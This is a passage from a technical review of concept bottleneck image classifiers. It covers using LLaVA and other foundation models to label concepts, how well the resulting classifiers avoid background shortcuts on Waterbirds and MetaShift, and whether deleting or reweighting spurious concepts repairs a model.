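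They then trained an annotation-based bottleneck on these answers as if people had given them. The concept extractor was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, and they trained the label predictor separately. The finished model classifies new images without LLaVA, so the labelling only has to be done once.

Labelling 428 concepts on 5,914 Waterbirds images with foundation models required about 2.5 million questions. At three minutes per image, this took 295 hours, or about 12 days, on two GPUs. Labelling MetaShift took 3 hours for 24 concepts on 1,105 images, and ImageNet-Opener took 11 hours for 42 concepts on 2,286 images.

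A program inserted the concepts into fixed templates, which produced some odd questions, such as "Does the object have a kitchen?" Another was about a blade "not overly sharp to touch", which can't be judged from a photograph. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to improve the wording.

### Four out of five "yes" answers were wrong

Waterbirds uses the CUB birds, so Kim and colleagues could compare LLaVA's answers with the human labels for the 112 CUB concepts. LLaVA reported 92% of the concepts labelled as present (recall), but only 21% of its "yes" answers matched the human labels (precision).

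Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) report in *Concepts Worth Having* that 20% of the labels in CUB are "yes". An annotator that answered "yes" to every question would therefore have a precision of about 0.20, almost the same as LLaVA's.

If 200 of 1,000 labels should be "yes" and the averages applied equally to all concepts, a recall of 0.92 would give 184 correct "yes" answers. A precision of 0.21 would mean about 876 "yes" answers in total, so 692 would be wrong. LLaVA would then answer "yes" for 92% of the concepts that are present and 87% of those that are absent.

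Some of these errors may come from the human labels, which describe the species and not the individual photograph. But Saralajew and colleagues report that crowdworkers who looked at the photographs disagreed with the class-level labels in only about 18% of cases. LLaVA would disagree in about 71%.

The tendency to answer "yes" also shows in the ImageNet-Opener model. It detected 21 of its 42 concepts in every correctly classified can opener and 19 in every correctly classified letter opener. Seventeen concepts were in both groups, so they couldn't help tell the two classes apart.

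Such labels can still train a useful classifier if the errors don't depend on the background. Suppose an annotator answers "yes" to "webbed feet" 92% of the time when the feet are there and 87% of the time when they aren't. An extractor trained on enough images learns to output about 0.92 and 0.87, and the label predictor can give this small difference a large weight. But if the annotator is also five percentage points more likely to answer "yes" when the picture contains water, the extractor learns a score that depends on the water as much as on the feet.

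Human labels in CUB can't have this second kind of error within a species, because every bird of a species has the same labels whatever its background. LLaVA labels each picture separately, so its labels can change with the background. Kim and colleagues ran their background probe on the bottleneck with human labels, but not on the one with LLaVA's labels. The evidence that LLaVA's errors are mostly harmless is therefore indirect and comes from the accuracy of the final classifier.

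LLaVA may also be biased on this dataset. When Kim and colleagues asked it directly whether each bird was a waterbird or a landbird, it leaned towards "waterbird", especially for landbirds on water. The accuracy figures they report for this test contradict each other, so the size of the bias is unclear.

### The wooden table

Kim and colleagues reviewed a random sample of images and answers to see what LLaVA got wrong. The model often confused the background with the object. For example, when an opener lay on a wooden table, LLaVA tended to answer that the opener was made of wood.

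They corrected this by removing the background and asking again. A person writes an instruction such as "ignore the background", and GPT-3 then calls a series of other models:

1. BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, names the main object.
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that can search for any object described in words, draws a box around it.
3. SAM, a segmentation model, cuts out the object inside the box.
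4. LLaVA answers the original question about the cut-out object.

An error in the first step carries through to the last. If BLIP-2 names the can instead of the can opener, LLaVA will answer a question about the can.

The researchers applied the procedure to two concepts in ImageNet-Opener. LLaVA's "yes" answers for "wood material" fell from 21% to 3% of can openers and from 41% to 11% of letter openers. Before the correction, LLaVA had labeled wood about twice as often for letter openers, so a concept meant to describe the opener could have served as a shortcut based on the table. Some letter openers do have wooden handles, and there were no human labels to show whether 11% is too low.

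The correction made little difference for "knife-like shape", since removing the background can't fix an error about the object itself. The share of "yes" answers fell from 90% to 86% for can openers, most of which presumably don't look like knives, and from 98.5% to 98.0% for letter openers.

Together, the two corrections raised accuracy on can openers without cans from 80.0% to 90.0%, and average accuracy from 82.4% to 86.1%. Kim and colleagues call the refinement automatic, but someone first has to notice the error, choose the concepts to correct and decide which tools would help. They report no such correction for Waterbirds.

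### Classification results

The table compares the resulting model with ordinary training (ERM) and two CLIP-based bottlenecks. It gives accuracy on the group that each test treats as the worst and, for two datasets, average accuracy.

| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, dogs | MetaShift, average | ImageNet-Opener, can openers without cans | ImageNet-Opener, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
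| ERM | 72.6% | 62.1% | 72.9% | 68.0% | 80.1% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 55.0% | 64.1% | 74.1% | 82.5% | 78.0% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 31.6% | 71.4% | 80.4% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Bottleneck with LLaVA's labels | 83.2% | 78.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 86.1% |
| Bottleneck with human labels | 85.0% | – | – | – | – |

The bottleneck with LLaVA's labels did better on the worst group than ERM and both CLIP-based bottlenecks in all three tests. On Waterbirds, it came within two percentage points of the model with human labels, a difference that could be due to chance, but it did not reach Group DRO's 91.4%.

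The Waterbirds models in this table used different concept lists, so Kim and colleagues also compared them on the same two lists: the 112 CUB concepts and 370 bird concepts from the Label-free paper.

| Concepts | Source of the concept scores or labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | CLIP (Post-hoc bottleneck) | 31.6% | 91.7% |
| 112 | LLaVA | 80.8% | 83.8% |
| 112 | People | 85.0% | 98.4% |
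| 370 | CLIP (Label-free bottleneck) | 55.0% | 82.8% |
| 370 | LLaVA | 80.5% | 94.1% |

With the same 112 concepts, worst-group accuracy was 49 points higher with LLaVA's labels than with CLIP's scores. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the choice of concepts doesn't explain the advantage. Average accuracy was eight points lower with LLaVA's labels, but this average weights each group by its share of the training set, so relying on the shortcut raises it.

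With the 112 concepts and LLaVA's labels, the average was also only three points above the worst group. The model was mediocre at telling the two kinds of bird apart, and about equally so in the largest group and the worst one. This would be expected if LLaVA made frequent errors that were mostly unrelated to the background.

However, the models differ in more than their concept labels. The CLIP-based bottlenecks used CLIP's image encoder, while the new model used a ResNet-50 trained on the task's own images. Its label predictor was also a small four-layer network, while the other two normally use a sparse linear layer. Training the same ResNet-50 and label predictor on rounded CLIP scores would show how much of the 49 points comes from LLaVA.

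The results on the other two datasets are weaker evidence. On ImageNet-Opener, the Post-hoc bottleneck had only three concepts, "sharp", "knife" and "opener", so its low accuracy shows little about CLIP. Without the correction for wooden tables, the new model scored 80.0% on can openers without cans, below the Label-free bottleneck's 82.5%.

On MetaShift, the "worst group" is the dog class, so a model can raise its worst-group accuracy by answering "dog" more often. The Post-hoc bottleneck had a slightly higher average accuracy than the new model, 80.4% against 80.0%. If the test set had equal numbers of cats and dogs, these averages imply that the Post-hoc bottleneck classified 89% of the cats correctly, compared with 82% for the new model. The new model's lead on dogs would then reflect a different balance between the classes, not better recognition overall.

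As with most methods in this field, all of these models relied on group labels for the validation images, because Kim and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on those images was highest. The method saves people from labelling concepts, but the results don't show how well the classifier would do if nobody knew about the shortcut.

### Why another study found much better labels

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared labels from three machine annotators with human labels on CUB, CelebA and Shapes3d. CelebA contains photographs of faces, with 39 attributes such as "wearing necktie". Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes, with 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes.

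| Annotator | Shapes3d, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Surprisingly, the annotators did best on fine details of birds and worst on plain coloured shapes. The researchers suggest that the artificial scenes were too unlike the annotators' training images. The CUB result is even harder to explain, because LLaVA-Phi3, a compact version of LLaVA, had a precision of 0.92, while the larger model that Kim and colleagues used had a precision of 0.21.

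Part of the difference probably comes from how the two papers calculate precision. The 2025 figures are macro averages, which for a yes/no concept normally means averaging the precision of the "yes" answers with that of the "no" answers. In the example with 1,000 labels, Kim and colleagues' LLaVA gave 124 "no" answers, of which 108 were correct, a precision of 0.87. Averaging this with the 0.21 precision of the "yes" answers would raise the reported precision to 0.54 for the same set of answers.

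The prompt probably explains most of the rest. For each image, it gave LLaVA-Phi3 the class name ("This is an image of [species]") before asking about the concept. In CUB, the species determines all 112 labels, so a language model that has learned what an albatross looks like can answer correctly without using the photograph. This would also explain the poor results on Shapes3d, where the class only indicates whether the scene contains a red pill-shaped object and does not determine most of the other concepts.

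Judging by its figures, Grounding DINO agreed with about 96% of the human labels, far more than the crowdworkers did when they looked at the photographs. Grounding DINO supplies the labels for a bottleneck called VLG-CBM. The original VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. If the researchers kept that design, the assignment alone would rule out most false "yes" labels.

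Telling the annotator each image's class makes the concept labels more accurate, but it can defeat the purpose of the bottleneck, because a concept labelled "yes" only on images of one class is nearly a copy of that class. De Santis and colleagues tested this in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* by replacing VLG-CBM's bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", each still assigned to certain species. The model was almost as accurate as an ordinary network while using only one or two phrases per prediction. When they instead searched for each concept in all images, accuracy fell considerably for both the real and the random concepts.

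This also matters for shortcuts, because a concept that can be positive only for waterbirds correlates with water about as strongly as the label does. Kim and colleagues left the class out of their prompt, which avoided this problem, so their precision of 0.21 better indicates what LLaVA could recognise from the pictures alone.

### Correct labels from poor concepts

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* also trained bottlenecks on the machine labels and measured the quality of the resulting concepts in three ways.

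LEAK measures leakage. It sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each number ℓ, it then trains one linear classifier on the model's scores for the first ℓ concepts and another on their true values. The gap between them is

gap(ℓ) = F₁(predicted concepts) − F₁(true concepts),

where F₁ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall in predicting the label. LEAK averages the gaps over all k values of ℓ, counting negative gaps as zero, and divides by the largest average that is possible. A value of 0 means that the scores never predict the label better than the true concepts do. A value near 1 means that even scores for irrelevant concepts reveal the label.

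Disentanglement measures whether each score carries information about just one concept. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, predicts the true concepts from the model's scores. If Pᵢⱼ is the share of score i's importance that goes into predicting true concept j, then

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ logₖ Pᵢⱼ.

This equals 1 if the score is useful for only one concept and 0 if it is equally useful for all k concepts. With 112 concepts, a "webbed feet" score that is equally useful for predicting webbed feet and black wings would get 0.85.

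Some concepts are correlated in reality, so even a perfect extractor can have entangled scores. The third measure, impurity, accounts for this by repeating the random-forest analysis with the true concepts as inputs and summing the squared differences between the two sets of importances. An impurity of 0 means that the scores are related to one another in the same way as the true concepts.

Each cell below lists results for three tasks, in this order: detecting a red pill-shaped object (Shapes3d), predicting a celebrity's gender (CelebA) and identifying a bird's species (CUB). LaBo, like the Post-hoc bottleneck, applies its label predictor directly to CLIP's similarity scores.

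| Bottleneck | F₁ for the label | LEAK (lower is better) | Disentanglement (higher is better) | Impurity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.99 / 0.95 / 0.69 | 0.18 / 0.41 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.08 / 0.13 / 0.09 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 labels | 0.54 / 0.95 / 0.66 | 0.14 / 0.99 / 0.02 | 0.20 / 0.39 / 0.27 | 0.16 / 0.16 / 0.15 |
| LaBo (CLIP) | 0.76 / 0.97 / 0.27 | 0.81 / 0.42 / 0.01 | 0.28 / 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.18 / 0.15 |
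| Label-free (CLIP) | 0.96 / 0.99 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.53 / 0.01 | 0.28 / 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.17 / 0.16 |
| VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.52 / 0.98 / 0.60 | 0.06 / 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.24 / 0.21 / 0.60 | 0.16 / 0.20 / 0.10 |

The Label-free bottleneck predicted the final label almost as well as the model with human concept labels on Shapes3d and CUB, and better on CelebA, but its disentanglement was far lower on all three. A user could not tell from the final-label accuracy alone that the concept scores meant something different from their names.

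The CelebA results are the most worrying for avoiding spurious correlations. With LLaVA-Phi3's labels, LEAK was 0.99, so gender could be predicted even from the scores for attributes that have little to do with it. Gender is the spurious feature in the usual CelebA task of recognising blond hair. In this experiment, the prompt gave the person's gender as the class name, which may have influenced the labels for every other attribute and so caused much of the leakage.

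Low values of LEAK are harder to interpret. A model whose scores predict almost nothing, like VLG-CBM on Shapes3d, also has little leakage. On CUB, the true concepts already identify the species, so the predicted ones can hardly do better once the list of concepts is long enough. This may be why the bottlenecks with machine labels leaked less on CUB than the one with human labels.

The paper's figures for concept accuracy are also hard to interpret. It describes them as areas under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 0.5, but lists only 0.31 for both CLIP-based bottlenecks on Shapes3d. In their 2026 follow-up, Debole and colleagues report 0.72 for the same two designs on the same dataset. The earlier figures are probably a different measure, such as the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores roughly the share of "yes" labels. The later figures still support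 the main conclusion, since the model with human labels scored 0.99.

### Labelling by newer models

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and newer models make far fewer false reports. De Santis and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 293 of the original CUB attributes, with 25 images for each, and compared its answers with the crowdworkers' answers for the same photographs. Its accuracy was 65.9% when it was given all 25 images in a grid and only the concept's name. Adding 25 example images of the concept raised accuracy to 69.5%, and also presenting the test images one at a time raised it to 74.0%.

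In a related test with the grid, GPT-4.1 reported a concept in about 20% of the images that lacked it, compared with 87% for LLaVA in the earlier calculation. The two tests used different human labels, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The crowdworkers' mistakes also limit how high any annotator can score.

Better labels cost more. De Santis and colleagues paid $0.14 to label about 1,000 images, arranged in grids, for one concept. At that rate, the 2.5 million labels that Kim and colleagues collected for Waterbirds would cost about $350. Asking about one image at a time takes 25 times as many calls, which would have raised the cost of labelling the concepts for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

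Whole objects are easier to label than parts of birds. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, asked Qwen3-VL, an open model, whether each of a list of objects was in a picture. On COCO, which has 80 common categories, the 30-billion-parameter version had an average precision of 80% and a recall of 90%. On 251 categories from Objects365, many of them rare or ambiguous, precision was 42% and recall 74%.

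Many errors came from ambiguous category names. "Tie" can mean a necktie or any kind of knot, and "marker" was supposed to mean a marker pen. Xie and colleagues improved the labels by having Qwen3-VL pick candidates from lists, then asking a yes/no question about each candidate with its name clarified. This method raised precision to 87% on COCO and 55% on Objects365, and took about a tenth of the computing time of asking about every category in every image.

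Xie and colleagues then trained image classifiers on the labels. On COCO, the classifier scored 82.8 out of 100 on a standard measure with the improved machine labels and 83.3 with human ones. On Objects365, the gap was 1.4 points. For some categories, the classifier trained on machine labels did better, which they attribute to mistakes by the human annotators. A considerable share of wrong labels thus did little harm to the classifiers, as with the Waterbirds bottleneck, but the COCO and Objects365 test images had the same correlations as the training data.

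Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. *DifFRACT* (2026) used the more recent Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to label generated images. In four of five experiments with three human annotators, the model agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. In experiments with one human annotator, agreement was 81% or higher on colour and negation, but 72% on counting and 63% on whether an edit had removed a reflection. A bottleneck's concept list may mix these kinds of question, so the model's overall accuracy can be high even when its labels for some concepts are close to useless.

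Researchers now routinely use foundation models to label concepts. For example, *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for the visual reasons behind models' answers, used GPT-5.4 to pick out, from a vocabulary of 3,011 concepts, those that its images' existing labels had missed.

### When the annotator expects what isn't there

An annotator's average accuracy matters less for robustness than whether its errors follow the spurious correlation. Multimodal models sometimes mark an absent object as present because the rest of the scene suggests it, as Hosseini and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini.

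The format of the question affects how often a model reports concepts that aren't in the image. Xie and colleagues found that a model asked to list everything in a picture tends to add absent objects. It writes the list one word at a time, so after "car" and "truck" it may add "bus" even if the visual evidence is weak. Separate yes/no questions, like those of Kim and colleagues, had higher precision because no answer depends on the previous ones. They don't remove the bias, because the model still receives the whole scene with each question. Hosseini and colleagues measured errors even when each question was about a single object.

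Several recent papers treat these errors as a form of spurious correlation. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) introduces a benchmark that separates them from ordinary failures of vision. Some of its questions are about absent objects unrelated to the scene, and others are about absent objects that would fit, such as a chair in a picture of a table. A third kind falsely implies that the object is present, for example by asking what colour the missing chair is. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) edits images to separate objects that normally appear together and measures how the answers change. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes some false reports to the backgrounds against which objects usually appear in the training data.

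De Santis and colleagues tested whether an annotator can learn a new false association from its examples. They replaced five of the 25 example images for a concept with images that lacked it but showed a second concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly reported the first concept in 23.2% of new images that showed only the second, compared with 19.8% of ordinary images without the first. They consider the difference negligible, and it was not statistically significant. But the test included only 293 new images that showed only the second concept, so the result is also compatible with an increase of about eight percentage points. The test doesn't cover associations that GPT-4.1 learned during training, which are more likely to cause problems.

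None of this work measures how often a foundation model labels a bird as having webbed feet because the picture contains water, which is the error that would matter most on Waterbirds. The dataset makes this easy to test directly. Researchers could paste the same bird onto a lake and into a forest, ask the model the same 112 questions about both pictures, and count how often its answers change. The human label is the same for both pictures, so the test would measure the model's bias even if that label were wrong.

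### Adding a few expert labels

People can label only some of the data. Debole and colleagues combine a small number of expert labels with a pre-trained image encoder, either CLIP or DINOv3 (which was trained on images without captions). They use only the encoder's image vectors, not its predictions of which concepts are present, on the assumption that images with similar vectors tend to share concepts.

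For each concept, they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for a new image from the labelled images closest to it and reports how uncertain the prediction is. The similarity between images a and b is

K = α² exp(−‖zₐ − z_b‖² / 2ρ²),

where zₐ and z_b are their vectors, α sets the scale of the output and ρ sets how quickly the influence of a labelled image fades with distance. They started with 40 fully labelled images and added 60 more in each of five rounds, asking about the concepts on which the model was least certain. A linear label predictor then learned from the predicted concepts for the whole training set.

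The table shows how well several models predicted the concepts, measured by an F₁ score averaged over "yes" and "no" answers. Derma is a set of about 10,000 images of skin lesions.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training images with expert labels | 0.71% | 1.4% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck, no expert labels | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM, no expert labels | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
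| Ordinary bottleneck, few expert labels | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Gaussian process with CLIP, few expert labels | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian process with DINOv3, few expert labels | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, all expert labels | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The gain on Derma is the most useful in practice, because general-purpose annotators handle medical concepts worst and experts charge most to label them. Models without expert labels could barely tell whether a concept was present, while 340 labelled images were enough to match a bottleneck trained on all the labelled images. The high score on CUB is less impressive because the dataset's labels describe species, so an encoder that groups birds by species can assign the right labels to photographs that don't show the relevant part.

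None of the four tests breaks a correlation between the concepts and the background. Two pictures can be close together in CLIP's embedding space just because both show a forest. If the experts happen to label mostly landbirds in forests, the Gaussian process could predict "no webbed feet" for an albatross in a forest. Choosing the 340 images to include birds on unusual backgrounds would help, but someone would have to know which backgrounds are unusual.

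## Does deleting a spurious concept repair the model?

Deleting a spurious concept can make a model more accurate on images that break the correlation, but it can also lower accuracy on the worst-performing group. Deletion changes only the label predictor. It doesn't remove the same information from the other concept scores or train the model to rely on better concepts. Repairs work better when the concepts marked as spurious are also used to retrain the model.

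### Setting a weight to zero

An intervention, as Koh and colleagues use the term, corrects one concept score for one image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted a single correction to apply to every image, so they edited the label predictor of their post-hoc bottleneck. If "dog" has a large weight for the class "table", a user sets that weight to zero. This requires no new data or retraining.

They tried it in 2023 on ten MetaShift tasks in which one class changed between training and testing. In one task, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, while the test pictures showed tables without dogs. They deleted the weight of the known spurious concept, either alone or followed by rescaling. Rescaling multiplies each remaining positive weight of the class by

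1 + (sum of deleted weights) / (sum of remaining weights).

If the deleted weight was 3 and the remaining weights are 2 and 1, those two double to 4 and 2. This keeps the class's total weight at 6, so it can still compete with the other classes.

| Model | Unedited | Weight deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Fine-tuned on images like the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
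| Hybrid version | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Deletion alone gained three percentage points, and deletion with rescaling gained nine, almost half the gain from fine-tuning. To make up for missing concepts, the hybrid version adds a second linear classifier that uses the full image vector. It gained less from the edits, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues expected, because the second classifier can still use the dog.

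In practice, nobody tells the user which concept is spurious, so the researchers asked 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, to edit models for nine such tasks. Each volunteer saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the class that changed and chose which to delete, without seeing the effect on accuracy. They deleted 3.65 concepts per model on average and took about 34 seconds.

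When volunteers deleted concepts from the plain version, its accuracy on the changed class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, and using the test data to help choose them raised it to 74.0%. Each of the 30 volunteers improved their models on average, but only eight improved every model. The hybrid version gained nearly as much as the plain one in this experiment, 9.4 points compared with 9.9 for the plain version.

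The study reports accuracy only for the class that changed, and a model can gain accuracy on one class by losing it on others. These results therefore don't show that deletion is the easy, dependable repair it appeared to be.

### How deletion can make a model worse

Suppose a toy model calculates a waterbird score as

2 × (webbed feet) + 3 × (water) − 2.5,

where each concept is 0 or 1 and a positive score means "waterbird". The model is right about a duck on a lake (2.5) and a crow in a forest (−2.5). It is wrong about a crow over a lake (0.5) and an albatross in a forest (−0.5).

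Deleting "water" gives every bird with webbed feet a score of −0.5 and every other bird −2.5, so the model now classifies every bird as a landbird. This corrects its answer for the crow over the lake but makes its answer for the duck on the lake wrong. The remaining concept, webbed feet, separates the two kinds of bird perfectly, but the constant of −2.5 was suited to a model that also used "water". Changing the constant to −1 makes all four answers correct.

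Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, found much the same pattern on Waterbirds. Their model takes its concept scores from CLIP but replaces each weight in the label predictor with a curve:

class score = constant + f₁(score of concept 1) + f₂(score of concept 2) + …

A curve can stay flat at low scores, rise steeply once the concept is clearly present, and then level off. To obtain the curves, the researchers train many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and split the result into one function per concept. They keep about ten concepts per class. Deleting a concept removes its curve from the sum.

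For Waterbirds, the model had selected four bird concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak" and "duck-like body", and seven concepts that the researchers counted as background: "harbor", "lake", "sea", "tree" and three textures. They say that landbirds on water and waterbirds on land appear only in the test set.

| Edit | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
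|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 58.0% | 34.9% | 89.3% |
| Background concepts deleted | 100.0% | 97.7% | 11.7% | 36.1% |
| Retrained on bird concepts only | 98.9% | 68.1% | 41.3% | 82.7% |
| Retrained on background concepts only | 99.1% | 47.6% | 23.2% | 90.0% |

After the deletion, the model called most birds landbirds. Accuracy rose by 40 points for landbirds on water but collapsed for waterbirds on both backgrounds, so checking only the first group would have made the repair look successful. Retraining on the bird concepts improved accuracy for both mismatched groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

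Even so, the retrained model classified only 41.3% of the waterbirds on land correctly. Retraining the label predictor can't remove the background information that Kim and colleagues' probe found in CLIP's scores for bird concepts, and using that information still helped the predictor fit the training data.

The paper also reports this test for an ordinary linear bottleneck, but its figures after deletion are hard to believe. Accuracy is 0% on both mismatched groups and 100% on both matched ones. A rule based purely on the background would give these results, which makes no sense for a model that has just lost its background concepts. Bénard and colleagues interpret them as a model that always gives a trivial answer, but a model that always answers "landbird" would be right about all landbirds, including those on water. The retrained linear model's figures don't have this problem, with accuracy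 improving from 61.2% to 74.5% on landbirds on water and from 22.1% to 35.2% on waterbirds on land.

### Short concept lists are fragile

Bénard and colleagues also repeated the 2023 MetaShift experiment, with five classes and about ten concepts per class. Deleting the spurious concept lowered the linear bottleneck's average accuracy over six tasks from 85.0% to 78.1%, whereas it had slightly raised accuracy in the original experiment. The accuracy of the model with curves fell only from 84.8% to 83.1%.

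In the most extreme case, the training pictures of beds mostly contained cats and the test pictures contained dogs. The linear model recognised 78% of the test beds before the researchers deleted the "cat" concept and none afterwards.

They conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the shortcut. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model had still recognised most of the beds in the test pictures, which contained dogs instead of cats. The "cat" score may also respond to dogs. Another possible cause is the range of CLIP's scores, which typically run from about 0.1 to 0.3. If a picture without a cat still scores 0.1, a weight of 50 on "cat" adds at least 5 to the bed score of every picture. Deleting the concept removes those 5 points, and other classes score higher. This is the same problem as the constant in the toy model, and it may be why rescaling helped so much in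 2023.

The number of concepts probably matters too. Bénard and colleagues cite a count of about 50 concepts per class for a Post-hoc bottleneck on CIFAR-10. A model that relies on 50 concepts can lose one without much harm, but a person can't easily read a list that long. Cutting the list to ten would make it readable, but the model would then rely more on each concept.

Deleting a concept can lower accuracy even when the concept has nothing to do with the class. On CIFAR-10, the linear bottleneck with ten concepts per class used 13 clearly irrelevant ones, such as "gymnastic apparatus" for trucks and "ruminant" for birds. Deleting them lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%, so their scores evidently helped the model recognise the classes even though their names were irrelevant. The model with curves had only five such concepts, and deleting them lowered its accuracy by about one percentage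 point.

### From marked concepts to a new training set

CBDebug, which Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, introduced, treats deletion as the first half of a repair. The second half uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. It estimates the background of each image from the model's own concept scores, so it doesn't need the annotations that Group DRO does:

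1. A user looks through the model's concepts and marks the spurious ones, such as "forest" and "lake". CBDebug deletes them from the label predictor.
2. The concept extractor scores every training image for the marked concepts. These scores serve as rough labels for the spurious features.
3. CBDebug gives each image a weight, so that unusual combinations, such as a waterbird in a forest, count for more.
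4. It adds pictures of the marked concepts to some of the images with low weights and leaves their class labels unchanged.
5. It retrains the model on the new images with the new weights.

The third step uses a technique called permutation weighting. CBDebug makes a copy of the training data in which it shuffles the class labels among the images. In the copy, the label has no connection to the background. A classifier then learns to tell the original pairs of label and concept scores from the shuffled ones. If η is its estimated probability that a pair came from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is

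u = η / (1 − η).

Waterbird images with a high "forest" score are rare in the original data but common in the shuffled copy, so η is close to 1 and their weight is large. With a perfect classifier, the weight equals the number of such images expected if label and background were independent, divided by the actual number.

The group sizes of Waterbirds show what this means. The training set has 4,795 images, of which 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have a land background. Only 56 show waterbirds on land. If the classifier knew the true backgrounds, each of these would get a weight of

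(1,113 × 3,554) / (4,795 × 56) = 14.7.

There are 1,241 images with a water background, and 1,057 of them show waterbirds. Each of these would get

(1,113 × 1,241) / (4,795 × 1,057) = 0.27.

A waterbird on land would therefore count 54 times as much as a waterbird on water. The next table compares these ideal weights with the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra obtained from the concepts one user marked.

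| Group | Training images | Ideal weight | Weight obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

With the ideal weights, land backgrounds would make up 74% of the total weight for both kinds of bird, and the background would no longer help to predict the label. The weights obtained give land backgrounds about 88% of the total for landbirds and 39% for waterbirds. These shares are much closer together than the unweighted 95% and 5%, but the background is still correlated with the label. The concept scores record the background imperfectly, and the user may not have marked every relevant concept.

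Very large weights make training unstable, because a few images dominate it. The fourth step is meant to reduce this by creating more images with unusual combinations. To get the probability of altering each image, CBDebug subtracts the image's weight from the largest weight, rescales the results to run from 0 to 1 and squares them. With the ideal weights, it would alter every waterbird on water and no waterbird on land.

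For the Post-hoc bottleneck, CBDebug alters an image by blending it with a generated picture of a marked concept, using 75% of the original and 25% of the generated picture. It might lay a faint bamboo forest over a photo of a duck on a lake and keep the label "waterbird". But CBDebug picks the marked concept at random, so it can also blend in another lake, which doesn't break the correlation.

### What six users achieved

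Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug with six graduate students in computer science. Each student marked concepts for two models on two datasets, Waterbirds and a version of MetaShift with cats indoors and dogs outdoors. The models were PIP-Net, whose concepts are recurring image patches without names, and a Post-hoc bottleneck built on a large CLIP model. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the six sessions, or over three training runs for the unedited models.

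| Method | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 84.5% | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Deletion | 13.9% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| Reweighting without added pictures | 55.6% | 87.3% | 74.2% | 56.1% |
| Added pictures without reweighting | 25.9% | 86.3% | 75.5% | 55.6% |
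| CBDebug | 51.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 57.3% |

Deletion alone made the Post-hoc bottleneck much worse on both datasets, but helped PIP-Net a little. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because the Post-hoc models used only about 10 to 30 concepts, whereas PIP-Net used 100 to 200. This fits the results of Bénard and colleagues, whose short concept lists were also fragile.

Ordinary retraining after deletion often restored the shortcut through related concepts. The original Post-hoc model's five most important concepts for waterbirds included "sea", "harbor" and "lake". After deletion and retraining, the top five included "beach" and "water". For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree". Users had seen only the concepts the model was using, so the retrained model could still use the others. After CBDebug, the top five concepts for both classes all described birds, though some look arbitrary,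 such as "orange nape" for waterbirds.

Reweighting accounts for most of the gain on the Post-hoc Waterbirds task. It did slightly better without the added pictures, but the difference between 55.6% and 51.9% means little because results varied by about 15 points from session to session. The full method did best in the other three columns.

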